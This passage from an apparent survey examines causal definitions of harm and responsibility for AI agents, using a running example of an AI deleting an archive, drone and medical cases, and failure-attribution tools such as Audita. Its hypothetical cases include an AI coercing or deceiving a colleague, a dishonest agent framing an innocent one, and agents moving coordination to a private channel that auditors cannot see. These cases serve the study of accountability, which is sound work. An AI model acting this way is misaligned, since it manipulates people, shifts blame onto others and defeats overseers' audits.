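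The 73.5% is less objective than it looks, because it depends on the noise assumption, the order of measurement, and a judgement about what the clinician ought to have known. Under the same method, a clinician who had used the system for years might deserve all of the blame. The remaining 26.5% is the part of the effect that this clinician could not be expected to foresee. It is not the AI's share of the blame, since nobody has assessed whether the AI's later recommendations would have been reasonable.

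Another of their tests shows that the method is biased in favour of agents that give instructions. A language model, the planner, tells two robots which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of the pink one it had been told to collect, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The method assigned the planner none of the effect and assigned the robot the entire part that ran through the agents. The planner can move objects only through the robots. If the method holds the robot's actions fixed, the new instruction changes nothing. If it lets them vary, they already include the robot's response to the instruction, which leaves nothing to assign to the planner. An AI that acted only by telling people what to do would also get a share of zero.

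### Who decides which routes count

All of these methods need somebody to choose which routes count before the calculation starts. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate "a complicated ethical decision". In the backup example, this choice reverses the verdict, because the AI did good only if the colleague's reaction is left out and did harm if it is counted. As with the choice of variables in a causal model, a company that sells the AI could choose the routes that clear the AI without getting any fact wrong.

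The model's structure does not distinguish between the ways an AI can influence a person. Suppose the colleague deletes the archive because of a message from the AI, and would otherwise have kept it. The message might threaten to expose the colleague's private emails unless the archive is deleted, falsely claim that a copy exists, argue honestly that the archive breaks a privacy rule, or be a routine storage report that happens to remind the colleague of an old plan. In all four cases, the direct effect is 0 and the effect through the colleague is 100. Uncertainty does not distinguish the cases either, because an AI that could predict the colleague perfectly would know in each one that the archive would survive if it sent nothing.

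Adding variables helps with some of these distinctions. Investigators can check whether the AI's statement was false and whether the colleague would have deleted the archive after hearing the truth. They can also test whether the AI would still have sent the message if it had gained nothing from the colleague's response. This shows whether the AI was counting on that response or whether it was a side effect. Neither check requires a view about how people should treat one another, but both require reliable counterfactuals.

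Coercion is harder. A natural test is whether refusing would leave the colleague worse off than if the AI had never sent the message. The threat to expose emails meets that test, but so does a legitimate warning that the AI will report a breach of the privacy rules unless the colleague removes the files. To treat the two differently, we need a view about what the AI is entitled to do and what the colleague is entitled to refuse. We need a similar view to classify honest persuasion that exploits someone's fear or exhaustion. Designers can write rules for these cases into the model, but they can't derive them from the causal calculation.

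## Defining harm when the victim would have been harmed anyway

Rules for AI systems usually forbid harm without specifying which ways of causing it count. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) notes that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act refers to harm more than 25 times. Under the most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. This is a version of the but-for test. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, compares how well off the person is with how well off they would be in the closest possible world where the act does not happen.

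The account gives the wrong answer in cases of preemption, as the but-for test does. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, discuss a well-known example in which Bobby Knight, enraged by a perceived slight, chokes a philosopher called Phil. Knight has learned to control his temper in anger management, and if he had not choked Phil, he would have dismembered him. Phil would have been worse off without the choking, so the account implies that the choking did not harm him. Similarly, it implies that an AI does not harm the owners of an archive by deleting it if the AI would otherwise have wiped the whole disk.

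### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula. It compares the agent's action a with a default action ā, such as giving a patient no treatment:

h = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here x is the context, y is the actual outcome, U is the person's utility, and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. The formula weights each y* by its probability, given what actually happened. The maximum counts only outcomes in which the person would have been better off, so benefits to some patients cannot cancel harm to others.

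Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction.

| Treatment | Recover | Recover, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

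An AI that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. Doctors prefer treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived. Richens and colleagues capture this preference by subtracting λ × h from the utility, where h is the harm and λ measures how averse the agent is to causing it. Any λ above 0 favours treatment 1. In a model of aripiprazole dosing, they found that a dose with 2% less benefit could cut the expected harm by 90%.

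The 10% figure assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have lived untreated and those who would have died. Outcome data alone cannot test this assumption, because no patient is both treated and untreated. Treatment 2 would harm no one if all the allergic patients would have died anyway, and 20% of patients if they would all have lived, yet the recovery rates would be the same. In a related result, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer cannot work out from an AI's behaviour alone how much harm the AI expects its decisions to do.

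### Alice, Eve and the golf clubs

In Richens and colleagues' preemption case, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs moments before Eve would have done so. Let A be 1 if Alice robs Bob, E be 1 if Eve does, and B be 1 if Bob keeps his clubs:

- E = 1 − A
- B = (1 − A) × (1 − E)

Bob's utility is B, and Alice's default action is not to rob him. If we change A to 0, E becomes 1 and Bob still loses his clubs, so the harm is max(0, 0 − 0) = 0. If we change A to 0 but hold E at its actual value of 0, Bob keeps his clubs and the harm is max(0, 1 − 0) = 1. The second calculation is a path-specific effect that leaves out the route through Eve.

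Holding E at its actual value restores the harm only because Eve did not rob Bob. If Alice and Eve had grabbed the clubs together, E would be 1, and holding it at 1 would leave the harm at 0.

The calculation also leaves out Alice's effect on Eve, which sometimes should count. Suppose Bob has $2, and Alice steals $1, which stops Eve from stealing both. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The same equations describe both cases. In each, Alice's act does a harm of 1 if we hold Eve's behaviour fixed and 0 if we let Eve respond. Richens and colleagues choose 1 for the theft and 0 for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to prevent the torture.

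Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way to choose the routes. A company could choose the routes that clear its AI, as it could with path-specific effects in general.

### A drone and a camp that others were about to attack

Beckers and colleagues build their own definition on actual causation, using the modified Halpern–Pearl version. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

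1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of utility.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

In one example, a military drone finds a camp and must decide whether to bomb it. The camp belongs either to refugees or to nearby rebels who are about to kill all the refugees, and the drone cannot tell which. It considers only the refugees' expected utility and bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees' camp.

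On the comparative account, the bombing did not harm the refugees, because they would have died anyway. The causal analysis uses the same equations as the preempted archive case, with the drone in place of the AI and the rebels in place of the colleague. If we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill the refugees and suppose the drone did not bomb them, the refugees survive. The bombing therefore caused them to die rather than live, and it harmed them if the default is being alive. Beckers and colleagues work through equations of this form for a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him.

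The drone's mistake follows from what it was told to maximise. If the camp belongs to the rebels, bombing it saves the refugees. If it belongs to the refugees, they die whether or not the drone bombs it. Bombing therefore looks worthwhile even if there is only a 1% chance that the camp belongs to the rebels.

A penalty for harm, calculated with the rebels' behaviour held fixed, would change this. Let p be the chance that the camp belongs to the rebels, let λ be the weight of the penalty, and count the refugees' survival as 1. Holding back scores 0, and bombing scores p − λ(1 − p). The drone then bombs only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is 90% when λ is 9.

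### The two definitions applied to the archive

For the archive cases, we take the default action to be doing nothing and the default utility to be that of owners who still have their archive. As before, the scores ignore the two steps of use that owners lose in the preempted case.

| Case | Formula with colleague free to respond | Formula with colleague's behaviour held fixed | Causal analysis |
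|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermined | 0 for each agent | 0 for each agent | The two deletions harm the owners together, but neither does alone |
| Preempted | 0 for the AI | 100 for the AI | The AI harms the owners |
| Joint | 100 for each agent | 100 for each agent | Each agent harms the owners |

Both repairs work in the preempted case, but neither makes the AI's deletion harmful by itself in the overdetermined case. An AI that must never harm anyone could delete the archive at the same moment as a colleague without breaking that rule. On the causal analysis, the two deletions are at least harmful together.

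The definitions also disagree about some failures to help. In an example from Richens and colleagues, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second shoots him because the officer doesn't. Under the causal analysis, we can imagine the officer attempting a rescue while the first sharpshooter holds fire, as he actually did. The soldier would then survive, so on this analysis the officer harmed him. Richens and colleagues think this is wrong, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. They conclude that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

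They also object that the causal analysis considers every alternative action. It therefore counts treatment 1 as harming patients who die after it but would have survived with treatment 2, which on the figures above is 16% of all patients. But 16% also die after treatment 2 when another option would have saved them, so the analysis no longer distinguishes between the two treatments. Comparing each treatment only with no treatment would restore the difference, but somebody would have to choose that restriction.

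### Accepting the zero, sharing the harm or dropping the comparison

Some philosophers keep the comparative account and accept its implications. Carlson and colleagues cite Björn Petersson, who holds that making a difference for the worse is essential to harming someone. On this view, an AI can act wrongly without doing harm. This is easier to accept in a theory of harm than in a safety rule, because a drone forbidden only to do harm could still bomb the refugees.

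Others say the agents harmed the victim together. Neil Feit developed this reply from a suggestion by Derek Parfit. In its simplest form, a group of acts harms a person if the person would have been better off had none of them happened, and the same is not true of any smaller group within it. The second condition excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing while two people shoot someone.

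This gives a plausible answer when two agents delete the archive at once, but Carlson and colleagues show that similar cases cause trouble:

- If one person shoots a victim dead and another then shoots the body, the two shots count as harming the victim together. Likewise, the colleague who arrives at step 5 and finds no archive belongs to a harmful pair.
- If two people inject substances that are toxic only when mixed, each injection harms the victim but the pair does not, because each passes the test alone. The same is true of the two approvals in the joint archive case.

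Feit's fuller account also counts as harmful any group made up of harmful groups, so the two injections together harm the victim. But this creates a problem when someone takes two pills for a terrible headache. Either pill alone would have cured it, while both together cure it and cause heartburn. He would have taken each pill whether or not he took the other, so each pill harms him, and therefore so does the pair. Yet he would have been worse off with neither pill, so the pair also benefits him overall. Carlson and colleagues regard this contradiction as fatal to the account.

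They would rather drop the comparative account. In their view, to harm someone is to affect that person's well-being negatively, and no comparison with what would otherwise have happened can fully capture that. This view fits our judgements about Knight and about the person who shoots a corpse, but it gives AI designers no formula to use.

Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, objects to the account more broadly, arguing that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been. Richens and colleagues' formula may be less vulnerable to this objection because it uses probabilities, but someone still has to supply them.

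Other philosophers change what the act is compared with. Thieme argues in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* that only some alternatives are relevant to a given situation. Daniel Immerman proposed a "Worse than Nothing" account, but Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that it fails when an agent does several things at once, as AI agents often do.

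### How the default decides the verdict

The default often determines whether an agent harms someone or merely fails to benefit them. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. The customer harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default is to receive one, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. Similarly, an AI that makes no backup harms the archive's owners only if they were entitled to expect one.

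The result also depends on whether the default is an action or a level of utility. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the formula gives no harm, because the doctor did that. Beckers and colleagues use this case against default actions. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, so we can use no treatment as the default instead.

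Default utilities have a similar weakness. If Alice steals money from Bob and Eve reimburses him, Bob is no worse off than before. When the default is his original wealth, the theft does not count as harm under the causal analysis. The same would be true if an AI deleted the archive and a colleague restored it.

The list of available actions can matter as much as the default. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, and its system allows a driver 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence, injuring its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. If the only options were the fence and the collision, the car harmed Bob but not strictly, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. If we believe him and include alerting him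 as an option, the harm is strict.

Some researchers compare actions in pairs. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an action that works better on average still harms any individual who would have done better under the other action. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that pairwise comparisons can go in a circle. They imagine three ways to manage latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

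| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms will end up prescribing weak antibiotics, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment.

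The circle arises because the doctor counts how many patients each switch harms and ignores how badly it harms them. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead, which makes all three options equal if the ranks serve as utilities. That avoids the circle, but it would also make Richens and colleagues' two treatments equal, although only one kills patients who would otherwise have lived.

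## Measuring responsibility in groups of AI agents and people

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent to fix, so most tools for investigating failures identify one agent and one step. This works when a failure has a single cause, but it works badly when two agents delete the same archive at once, when the failure required two approvals, or when one agent does something that another would have done two steps later.

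### One culprit per failure

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most of these tools use. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of language-model agents. Three experts labelled each run with its decisive error, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run had several decisive errors, they chose the earliest. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels, partly because several agents had often made mistakes in the same run.

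In the joint archive case, either refusal would have saved the archive. Both approvals therefore count as decisive errors, and the label goes to whoever approved first. In the preempted case, the answer depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang et al. leave the earlier steps unchanged and make the later ones correct, so the colleague does not delete the archive at step 5 and the AI's deletion is the decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) lets the run continue by itself after the correction, so the colleague deletes the archive and the run has no decisive error. Neither version can describe two simultaneous deletions, because both allow only one action per step.

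*DCFA* (2026) covers failures that no single correction would prevent, but it still picks the one step whose correction would reduce the failure most. If two steps each make a deletion sufficient to cause the loss, correcting either one alone reduces the loss by 0, so the two steps tie. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and attributes such harm only to the participating agents together.

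In the original tests, the best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Scores have risen since. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked current models to find the error. Anthropic's Opus 5 identified the agent in 66.7% of the benchmark's short, algorithm-generated logs and the step in 50.8%. On the longer hand-crafted logs, it scored 82.1% and 35.7%. All the paper's percentages for hand-crafted logs are multiples of 1/28, however, which suggests a test set of only 28 logs. A specialised method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 72.3% for agents and 50.0% for steps over both kinds of log. The method in *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received, without access to the correct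 answers to the tasks. It identified the step in 54.0% of the algorithm-generated runs and 31.0% of the hand-crafted ones.

The labels may explain some of the remaining errors. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 failed runs. They disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code. Several answers sampled from the same model together covered many of the steps that different experts had marked. A benchmark with one label per run would count most of those answers as wrong.

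### How Audita grades each agent

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system that gives every agent a grade between 0 and 1 instead of naming a culprit. It works in four steps:

1. Agents sign every message they send. Each message lists the earlier messages it responds to and the change it is meant to make. The system seals the record at regular intervals, so nobody can later alter or remove a message without leaving a trace.
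2. The operator declares the bad outcome, such as the loss of the archive. A gate then removes every command whose intended effect never happened or never contributed to that outcome.
3. The system applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining commands. It looks for the smallest set of commands, X, that counts as a cause when another set of facts, W, keeps its actual values. The grade is 1 divided by the number of items in X and W together, which is a version of the degree of responsibility. An agent receives the highest grade that any of its messages earns.
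4. The system re-runs the episode without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the outcome becomes less likely by a set margin.

When two agents delete the archive at once, X contains both deletions and W is empty, so each agent's grade is 1/2. In the joint case, each approval is a cause by itself, so each agent's grade is 1. In the preempted case, the colleague's command arrived at an empty folder, so the gate removes it. The colleague's grade is 0 and the AI's is 1.

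The AI keeps its grade at the fourth step only if the re-run also leaves out the colleague's command. If the colleague were free to act at step 5, they would delete the archive, and the AI's deletion would fail the check. The re-run therefore confirms that the archive would have survived if neither agent had acted, but it does not show that the AI could have saved it.

Audita then compares each agent's conduct with a list of duties registered in advance. An agent is culpable only if it contributed to the outcome and broke a duty, as in negligence law. Audita would record that a colleague who tried to delete the archive against orders at step 5 broke a duty but did not cause the loss.

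### Maths problems and simulated accidents

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language-model agents solving school maths problems. A planner set out the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined their answers under a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults in three batches of 480 cases. A solver and the aggregator jointly caused 56 of 57 failures in one batch, 43 of 47 in another and 39 of 41 in the last, though the researchers had expected few joint causes. The reported range is 95–98%, but 43 of 47 is 91.5%. Across all three batches, the total is 138 of 145, or 95%.

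These counts depend on the aggregator's duty. Suppose the aggregator is required to take a majority vote but instead passes on the answer of the one solver that made a mistake. The failure would not have happened if that solver had been correct or if the aggregator had followed the rule, so both pass the but-for test. The more agents an operator makes responsible for catching mistakes, the more failures will have joint causes. Du and Chen found a similar pattern in Who&When, where in 58.7% of runs a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error and was not labeled as responsible.

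Their own benchmark, CulpaBench, simulates accidents in a factory full of robots, using patterns from 42 public accident records. The table gives each method's error, the sum of the differences between its grades and the correct ones.

| Method | Maths problems | Two sufficient commands | Second command had no effect | Preempted command | Missing order to halt | Chain of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
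| Audita | 0.170 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Removing one command at a time | 0.408 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 0 |

Du and Chen derived the correct grades from the same definition of responsibility that Audita computes, so Audita's row of zeros shows only that the program applies the definition properly. The comparison doesn't test whether 1/2 is the right grade for someone who deletes an archive at the same moment as a colleague.

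The duties account for much of the improvement. Without them, Audita did no better on the maths problems than a method that removes one command at a time. That method also scored perfectly on preempted commands. It would not have done so if a backup had been ready to cause the same accident, so the benchmark's preempted commands were probably not live backups like the colleague at step 5. The harder case, with a live backup, remains untested.

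The columns for two sufficient commands and for a second command with no effect show why it helps to record what each command did. The messages are identical in both patterns, so a judge that reads only the messages has to give the same answer to both. The patterns differ only in whether the second command had an effect, which a deletion log can show by recording which command removed the archive.

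Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents in which nobody was at fault. The language-model judges blamed someone every time, although their instructions allowed the answer "NONE". Audita blamed nobody. The judges used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and a stronger model might wrongly blame someone less often. But the answer format allowed only one name, so even a perfect judge could not report that two agents each had a grade of 1/2.

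### Honest errors and framed agents

A solver can follow every duty, reason consistently and still get the wrong answer, which Du and Chen call an honest error. One version of Audita is given the correct answers to the maths problems and treats an honest error as a breach of duty. Another checks each agent only against its own messages and registered duties, and doesn't treat an honest error as a breach. The benchmark doesn't count an agent as negligent if it broke no duty, so the second version had a slightly lower error (0.159 against 0.170) despite having less information. Similarly, an AI that made every required check and still mistook the archive for a duplicate would be a cause of the archive's loss without being culpable.

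Du and Chen prove that if agents can make honest errors, no standard based on the record alone can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong answer that caused harm.

They also show that a dishonest agent can turn an innocent one into a but-for cause. Suppose an AI adopts the policy of deleting the archive only if the colleague sends the weekly storage report. When the colleague sends it, the AI deletes the archive and cites the report as its reason. The archive would have survived without the report, so sending the report passes the but-for test, a re-run confirms the result, and the colleague's grade is 1. Signatures do not prevent this attack, because every message is genuine. In another version, the AI arranges an otherwise unavoidable loss so that only the colleague could have prevented it.

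In 600 simulated attacks of these two kinds, the innocent agent's grade was always 1, but Audita never classified it as culpable because it had broken no duty. Audita identified the attacker each time by checking whose departure from an agreed standard of conduct had made the innocent agent's act decisive. Setting penalties by the grades alone would have punished the innocent agent every time.

### Taking away another road user's options

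George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how far one road user restricts another's safe choices. They consider every acceleration that the affected road user could choose over a short period, and remove those that would lead to a collision. If V is the size of the range that remains, the other road user's score is

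(V after its expected move − V after its actual move) / V after its expected move

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The expected move is whatever the norms of the road require, such as keeping the same speed and direction. The score runs from −1 to 1.

In their example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe accelerations, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down and gives the robot about 10% more room, so the pedestrian scores −0.1. The robot's score depends on the choices it took away, not on what the pedestrian then did, so the measure also covers near misses.

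George and colleagues point out that the measure fails when an outcome is overdetermined. For example, two vehicles accelerate towards a third standing between them, which has no safe move. If either of the two had stayed where it was, the other would still have hit the third vehicle, whatever the third did. V is therefore 0 in both comparisons and each of the two scores 0, although together they removed every safe choice. The researchers recommend measures of group responsibility for such cases.

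The score can also fall when the other vehicles block more moves. Suppose the vehicle in the middle would have ten safe moves without the other two, but the first blocks moves 1 to 6 and the second blocks moves 5 to 10. Without the first, moves 1 to 4 would be safe, so it scores (4 − 0)/4 = 1. Without the second, moves 7 to 10 would be safe, so it also scores 1. If each had blocked all ten moves, both would have scored 0.

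*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) uses a similar comparison to train automated cars to merge. It measures each car's responsibility by how much more risk the car creates than a safe reference policy would.

### What each agent knew when it acted

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* adds a variable for what each agent knew at each step. In its simplest example, an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have tried again a step later if the water had still been clean. The victim survives only if the assassin refrains at both steps, so the but-for test gives an odd joint cause made up of poisoning the water and later not poisoning it. Under the paper's definition, an action belongs to the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined situation. At the second step, the assassin would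 have seen clean water instead of poisoned water, so holding off then is a background condition and only the poisoning is a cause.

The definition also handles the preempted archive case if the colleague looks before acting. At step 5 the colleague sees an empty folder and does nothing, but would have seen a full one without the AI's deletion. The colleague's inaction therefore counts as a background condition, and the AI's deletion is the cause. If the colleague instead sends the deletion command without looking, they have the same information with or without the AI's deletion. The late command then counts as part of the cause together with the AI's deletion, although it removed nothing. The definition depends only on what agents did and knew, so it needs something like Audita's gate to exclude a command that arrived too late.

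The paper also changes how the degree of responsibility is measured. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the assassin's degree is 1 if there was no plan to try again and 1/2 if there was, so an agent can lower its responsibility by planning more bad acts. The new measure does not count an agent's own background conditions, so the degree is 1 either way. An AI that deletes something therefore has the same degree of responsibility whether or not it would have retried after a failure. This applies only to the agent's own plans. If the backup is a colleague, the AI's degree is still 1/2, and the same would be true if the backup were a second copy of the AI that counted as a separate agent.

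In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, the agents could take 12 actions in total. In most runs, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counted at least two actions as parts of causes even though the agents would have had different information when choosing them. Correcting for this and the related problem of unnecessary causes changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The maximum total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure.

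### What an AI should have asked

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) consider an AI that decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They first measure how much this arrangement raises the chance of a mistake compared with leaving everything to the person, and reduce the blame if it also saves time or money. They then class a particular mistake as inevitable if the person would have made it too, and avoidable otherwise.

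| Mistake | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging system |
| Inevitable, and the AI flagged the case | The person |
| Inevitable, and the AI did not flag the case | The AI and whoever designed the flagging system |

The last row departs from the but-for test because the AI is responsible for not flagging the case, even though flagging it would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues justify this by judging the AI on what it should have assumed, which is that asking a person might help. By the same reasoning, an AI that deletes the archive without asking is responsible for the loss even if the colleague would have approved.

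A practical advantage of this rule, not mentioned in the paper, is that nobody has to work out what the person would have done. If the AI did not flag a case, the same parties are responsible whether or not the person would have made the same mistake. The drawback is that the rule no longer distinguishes an AI whose mistake the person would have avoided from one whose mistake the person would also have made.

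### Re-runs, records and duties

Re-running an episode exactly requires fixed model weights, controlled randomness and a server that handles one re-run at a time, because processing several together slightly changes the arithmetic. Models accessed over the internet rarely offer these conditions, so for these models Audita has to repeat each re-run many times and report a probability. A human colleague can't be re-run, so any claim about what the colleague would have done at step 5 is a forecast. The Who&When logs can't be re-run either, and on them a reduced version of Audita found the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for judges using the same model.

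The search for causes also slows as the number of commands grows. Du and Chen's program took about one second with 8 commands to consider and 62 seconds with 14, so the time roughly doubled with each added command. At that rate, 20 commands would take more than an hour.

Missing records do less damage if the system reports that they are missing. When someone deletes one of two sufficient commands from the record, Audita gives the other agent's grade as between 1/2 and 1, since that agent may have acted alone. Messages that never entered the record are harder to handle. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination to a private channel, 0.157 of the responsibility disappeared from the results, although none of it moved to an innocent agent. People who work together talk in corridors and on the phone, so an investigator should expect such gaps whenever some of the agents are human.

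Someone also has to define the duties, and findings of responsibility depend on how they are defined. When Du and Chen kept the facts of each incident the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. George and colleagues' scores similarly depend on which move is expected in traffic, because a road user who makes the expected move always scores 0. An operator that never gave its AI a duty to ask before deleting files could use a complete and genuine record to show that the AI had broken no duty.

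## Counting a joint outcome in full for each contributor or dividing it into shares

Once investigators know which agents caused an outcome, someone may still have to decide how much of it to attribute to each. Suppose a damaged archive worth 100 can be restored only if a colleague supplies the password and an AI rebuilds the index. Full-counterfactual accounting, or full counting, gives each contributor its but-for score, which is 100 for both. Share-of-total accounting divides the 100 into shares that add up to the total, so each gets 50.

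Suppose the colleague has already supplied the password, the AI's work would cost 60, and the result is worth 100 to the owners. They gain 40 if the AI goes ahead, but an AI that counts only half the result, 50, refuses because that is less than the cost. Counting the result in full gives the right incentive here, as it does with penalties, because it measures what the agent's choice changes.

Now suppose nobody has started and each contributor's work costs 60. The restoration would cost 120, but the archive is worth only 100. If each contributor expects the other to take part and counts the full 100, both go ahead and the owners lose 20. If each counts only a share of 50, both decline because the work costs 60. Shares also keep total payments within the benefit. The owners can pay two contributors 50 each out of 100, but paying both in full would cost 200, just as full penalties for ten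 approvals added up to ten times the loss.

### Parfit's rescue missions

The best-known argument against shares comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the first rescue mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift. Five people are available, and one of them could, acting alone, save ten other people. If all five go to the platform, each one's share is 20 lives. If the person who could save the ten compares 20 with 10, they stay at the platform and the ten die, even though the other four would have saved the miners anyway. The same mistake occurs if this person goes with three others while the fifth stands by. Each share is then 25, but the fifth would have filled the empty place.

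In the second mission, only four people are available and the rescue needs all of them. One of them could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Each rescuer's share of the hundred lives is 25, so a rescuer guided by shares goes to save the 50, and the hundred die.

| Mission | Rescuer's choice | Total lives saved | Full count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Join the other four | 100 | 0 | 20 |
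| First | Save ten elsewhere | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | Join the other three | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Second | Save fifty elsewhere | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In both missions, choosing the option with the higher full count saves more people than choosing the one with the higher share. Chappell (2021) concludes in *Parfit's Ethics* that dividing the totals by the size of the group adds no moral insight.

An AI rewarded for recovering files would make the same mistakes. If its reward were its share of the outcome, it would join four agents who don't need its help instead of three who do.

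The table also works for an impact penalty, except that lower numbers are better. Suppose an AI has to free disk space, and can either approve the deletion of an archive worth 100 or delete a folder by acting alone. In the first version, four other agents will approve the archive's deletion anyway, four approvals are enough, and the folder is worth 10. A penalty based on equal shares is 20 for approving and 10 for deleting the folder. The AI therefore deletes the folder, and the owners lose 110 instead of the 100 they would have lost if it had approved. In the second version, three other agents will approve, but the archive's deletion also needs the AI's approval, and the folder is worth 50. The penalty is 25 for approving and 50 for deleting the folder, so the AI approves and the owners lose 100 instead of 50.

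Full penalties lead to the smaller loss both times, as long as the AI's forecast about the other agents is right.

Parfit considers two corrections to the share view. The first subtracts any reduction that an agent causes in other people's shares. In the first mission, the fifth rescuer to join lowers the other four shares from 25 to 20, a total reduction of 20, so the corrected figure is 20 − 20 = 0. The second correction adds any increase. In the second mission, each rescuer raises the other three shares from 0 to 25, which gives 25 + 75 = 100. Both figures now match the full counts. Because shares add up to the total, an agent's own share plus the change it makes to everyone else's must equal the change it makes to the total.

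### The Shapley value

Equal division is only the simplest way to set shares. The Shapley value, which Triantafyllou and colleagues used for an AI and a clinician, averages what each agent adds over every order of joining. If there are n agents and v(C) is the outcome that a group C would produce without the others, agent i's value is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where |C| is the number of agents in C and the sum runs over every group that leaves out i. The values add up to the total, agents with the same effect get the same value, an agent that never adds anything gets 0, and the values for two separate outcomes can be added together. As Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, explains, these properties determine the formula.

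With two agents there are only two orders, so each agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds by joining first and by joining second. For the archive cases:

| Case | Loss the AI adds if first | Loss the AI adds if second | AI's Shapley value | Colleague's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermined | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Preempted | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Joint | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

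The Shapley value gives the AI a share of 50 in both the overdetermined case and the joint one. The AI's refusal would save nothing in the first case and the whole archive in the second, so a penalty of 50 is too high in the first and too low in the second. The full counts are 0 and 100 respectively.

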